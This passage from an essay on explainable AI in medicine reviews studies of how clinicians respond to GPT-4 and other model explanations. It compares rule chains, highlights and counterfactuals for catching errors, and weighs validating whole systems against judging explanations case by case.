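The ranges depend on whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Clinicians accepted wrong advice far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with a diagnosis alone. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a diagnosis alone seems to come mostly from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and from clinicians being more willing to follow correct advice.

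Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of GPT-4's answers, and the step-by-step group still did better. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the group's advantage was no longer significant. The evidence on errors is also limited, because GPT-4's step-by-step answers were 80% accurate, so only four of the 20 were wrong. The researchers also counted advice as followed whenever a radiologist's diagnosis matched it, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake unaided.

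GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so in this experiment the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than they gained by catching errors. The result could differ with a model that makes different kinds of errors, and an average over 20 cases doesn't show which patients would have been harmed.

Some results are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 79.9% with AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations added. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations improved clinicians' combined score for agreeing with correct recommendations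 and rejecting incorrect ones. However, a combined score can fail to show a trade-off like the one in the metformin example.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. Ud Din and colleagues found one reliable study of live use, in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Experiments in which the AI's answer is the main thing on the screen may therefore exaggerate its influence, whether helpful or harmful.

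### Predicting when a model will fail

An experiment outside medicine came closer to measuring error detection than most clinical studies do. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 people with no background in image recognition and showed them a network that identifies birds in photographs. One group saw only the network's predictions, while eight other groups also saw explanations, each of a different type. Participants then predicted whether the network would get each image right or wrong.

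Five of the groups saw highlighted regions of the image and predicted the network's successes and failures no better than the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation helped significantly. One showed how much a concept, such as stripes, mattered to the prediction, and the other showed what change to the image would have led to a different answer. In another test, the highlights did not help people tell a more reliable network from a less reliable one.

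Despite the paper's title, none of the five methods displays attention weights. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any map of important image regions, and the five methods include LIME and several based on gradients. They chose images because earlier work had found such maps reasonably faithful on images. Their result is therefore another sign that a faithful highlight may not help people judge a model, but they did not test attention weights on clinic notes.

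The clinicians in Brown and colleagues' study preferred feature scores to counterfactuals, whereas in this study the counterfactuals helped and the highlights didn't. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the people, tasks and displays all differed, but they show why a hospital shouldn't choose a display by asking doctors which one they like.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports another non-clinical experiment, in which people judged claims with the help of an AI system. The type of explanation made no significant difference to over-reliance, but some participants found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence. A link to the laboratory report is meant to encourage this kind of comparison.

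### Rule chains against highlights

None of these studies compares a proof chain from a rule engine with attention highlights. Of the 51 studies Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, two showed clinicians attention maps, three showed them rules, and none showed both.

The nearest comparisons are between rules and feature scores. Brown and colleagues list earlier comparisons by Jacobs, Bergomi, Schoonderwoerd and their colleagues. These mainly measured how much the explanations influenced clinicians, or how well clinicians understood and trusted them. In the study with 86% compliance, clinicians saw both SHAP scores and rules from a decision tree, and preferred SHAP in 58% of cases. The 86% is an overall figure, so it doesn't show which type of explanation made wrong predictions easier to spot.

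The rules in Brown and colleagues' study also differ quite a lot from a proof chain. A typical rule classes a patient as high-risk if lactate was above 1.4, breathing rate above 20, heart rate above 92, and the oxygen supplied above 21%. A search program found these limits by testing the network, so they describe the network's behaviour. Doctors can't look them up in a guideline, whereas they can look up the limit of 30 on the metformin label.

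A proof chain might help doctors catch more errors than attention weights do, because each line gives them something definite to check. But it might also help less. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* reports that rule-based explanations are persuasive and often increase reliance on wrong predictions. A neat five-line derivation from another patient's blood sample could look more convincing than a few words shaded by attention weight. Length is also an obstacle. In Brown and colleagues' study, 32 of 38 participants preferred a short list of the main conditions to the full list, and they would miss an error in a condition the short list left out.

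Researchers could easily test this by planting errors in a set of metformin alerts, such as a swapped blood sample, an outdated medication list and a limit of 45 instead of 30. They would randomly assign doctors to see the shaded note, the linked sentence or the rule chain, then count the wrong alerts each group caught and the correct ones it rejected. Doctors should have about as much time as in a real appointment, because a rule chain can't help if they don't have time to open it.

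### Validating the system instead

Given these results, some researchers would have hospitals validate the whole system instead of asking clinicians to judge AI advice by its explanation. The hospital would test the system's outputs against known outcomes before and during use, and clinicians would rely on its measured performance. Afroogh and colleagues favour verification partly because of the user studies. They cite evidence that explanations can impair people's ability to detect errors, and warn that an explanation can make a biased decision look objective.

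The *JAMA* experiment supports this position. Clinicians who saw one X-ray at a time mostly failed to recognise the model's bias, even with the heatmap. A hospital that tested the model separately on patients over 80 would have found that it diagnosed pneumonia far too often, without needing any explanation. Separate testing would also expose a coding model that relies on the kidney clinic's letterhead.

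Validation also makes people with the time and data to check the model responsible for doing so. *From model failure to system harm* cites the argument that a clinician's presence isn't meaningful oversight unless the clinician has the knowledge, attention, authority and opportunity to intervene. A doctor with one minute and a heatmap may have the authority but lack the other three.

The main objection is that validation provides little information about an error in one patient. Suppose testing shows that 98% of metformin alerts are right. That figure is the same for a patient whose eGFR really was 27 and for one whose record contains someone else's result. If the system raises 10,000 alerts a year, about 200 will be wrong, and the validation report doesn't show which ones. Testing narrower groups, such as women over 70 with diabetes, gives a more relevant percentage but doesn't reveal which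 sample was swapped.

This objection doesn't justify every explanation. The shaded note would look the same for both patients, with "eGFR 27" in dark grey, so it would be no more helpful than the 98%. The rule chain would also look the same, but its second line links to the laboratory report. A doctor who opens the report may see that the sample was taken on a day when the patient wasn't in the clinic. If the laboratory mislabelled a sample from a day when the patient was there, the doctor will need another reason to doubt the number, such as an eGFR of 80 a month earlier.
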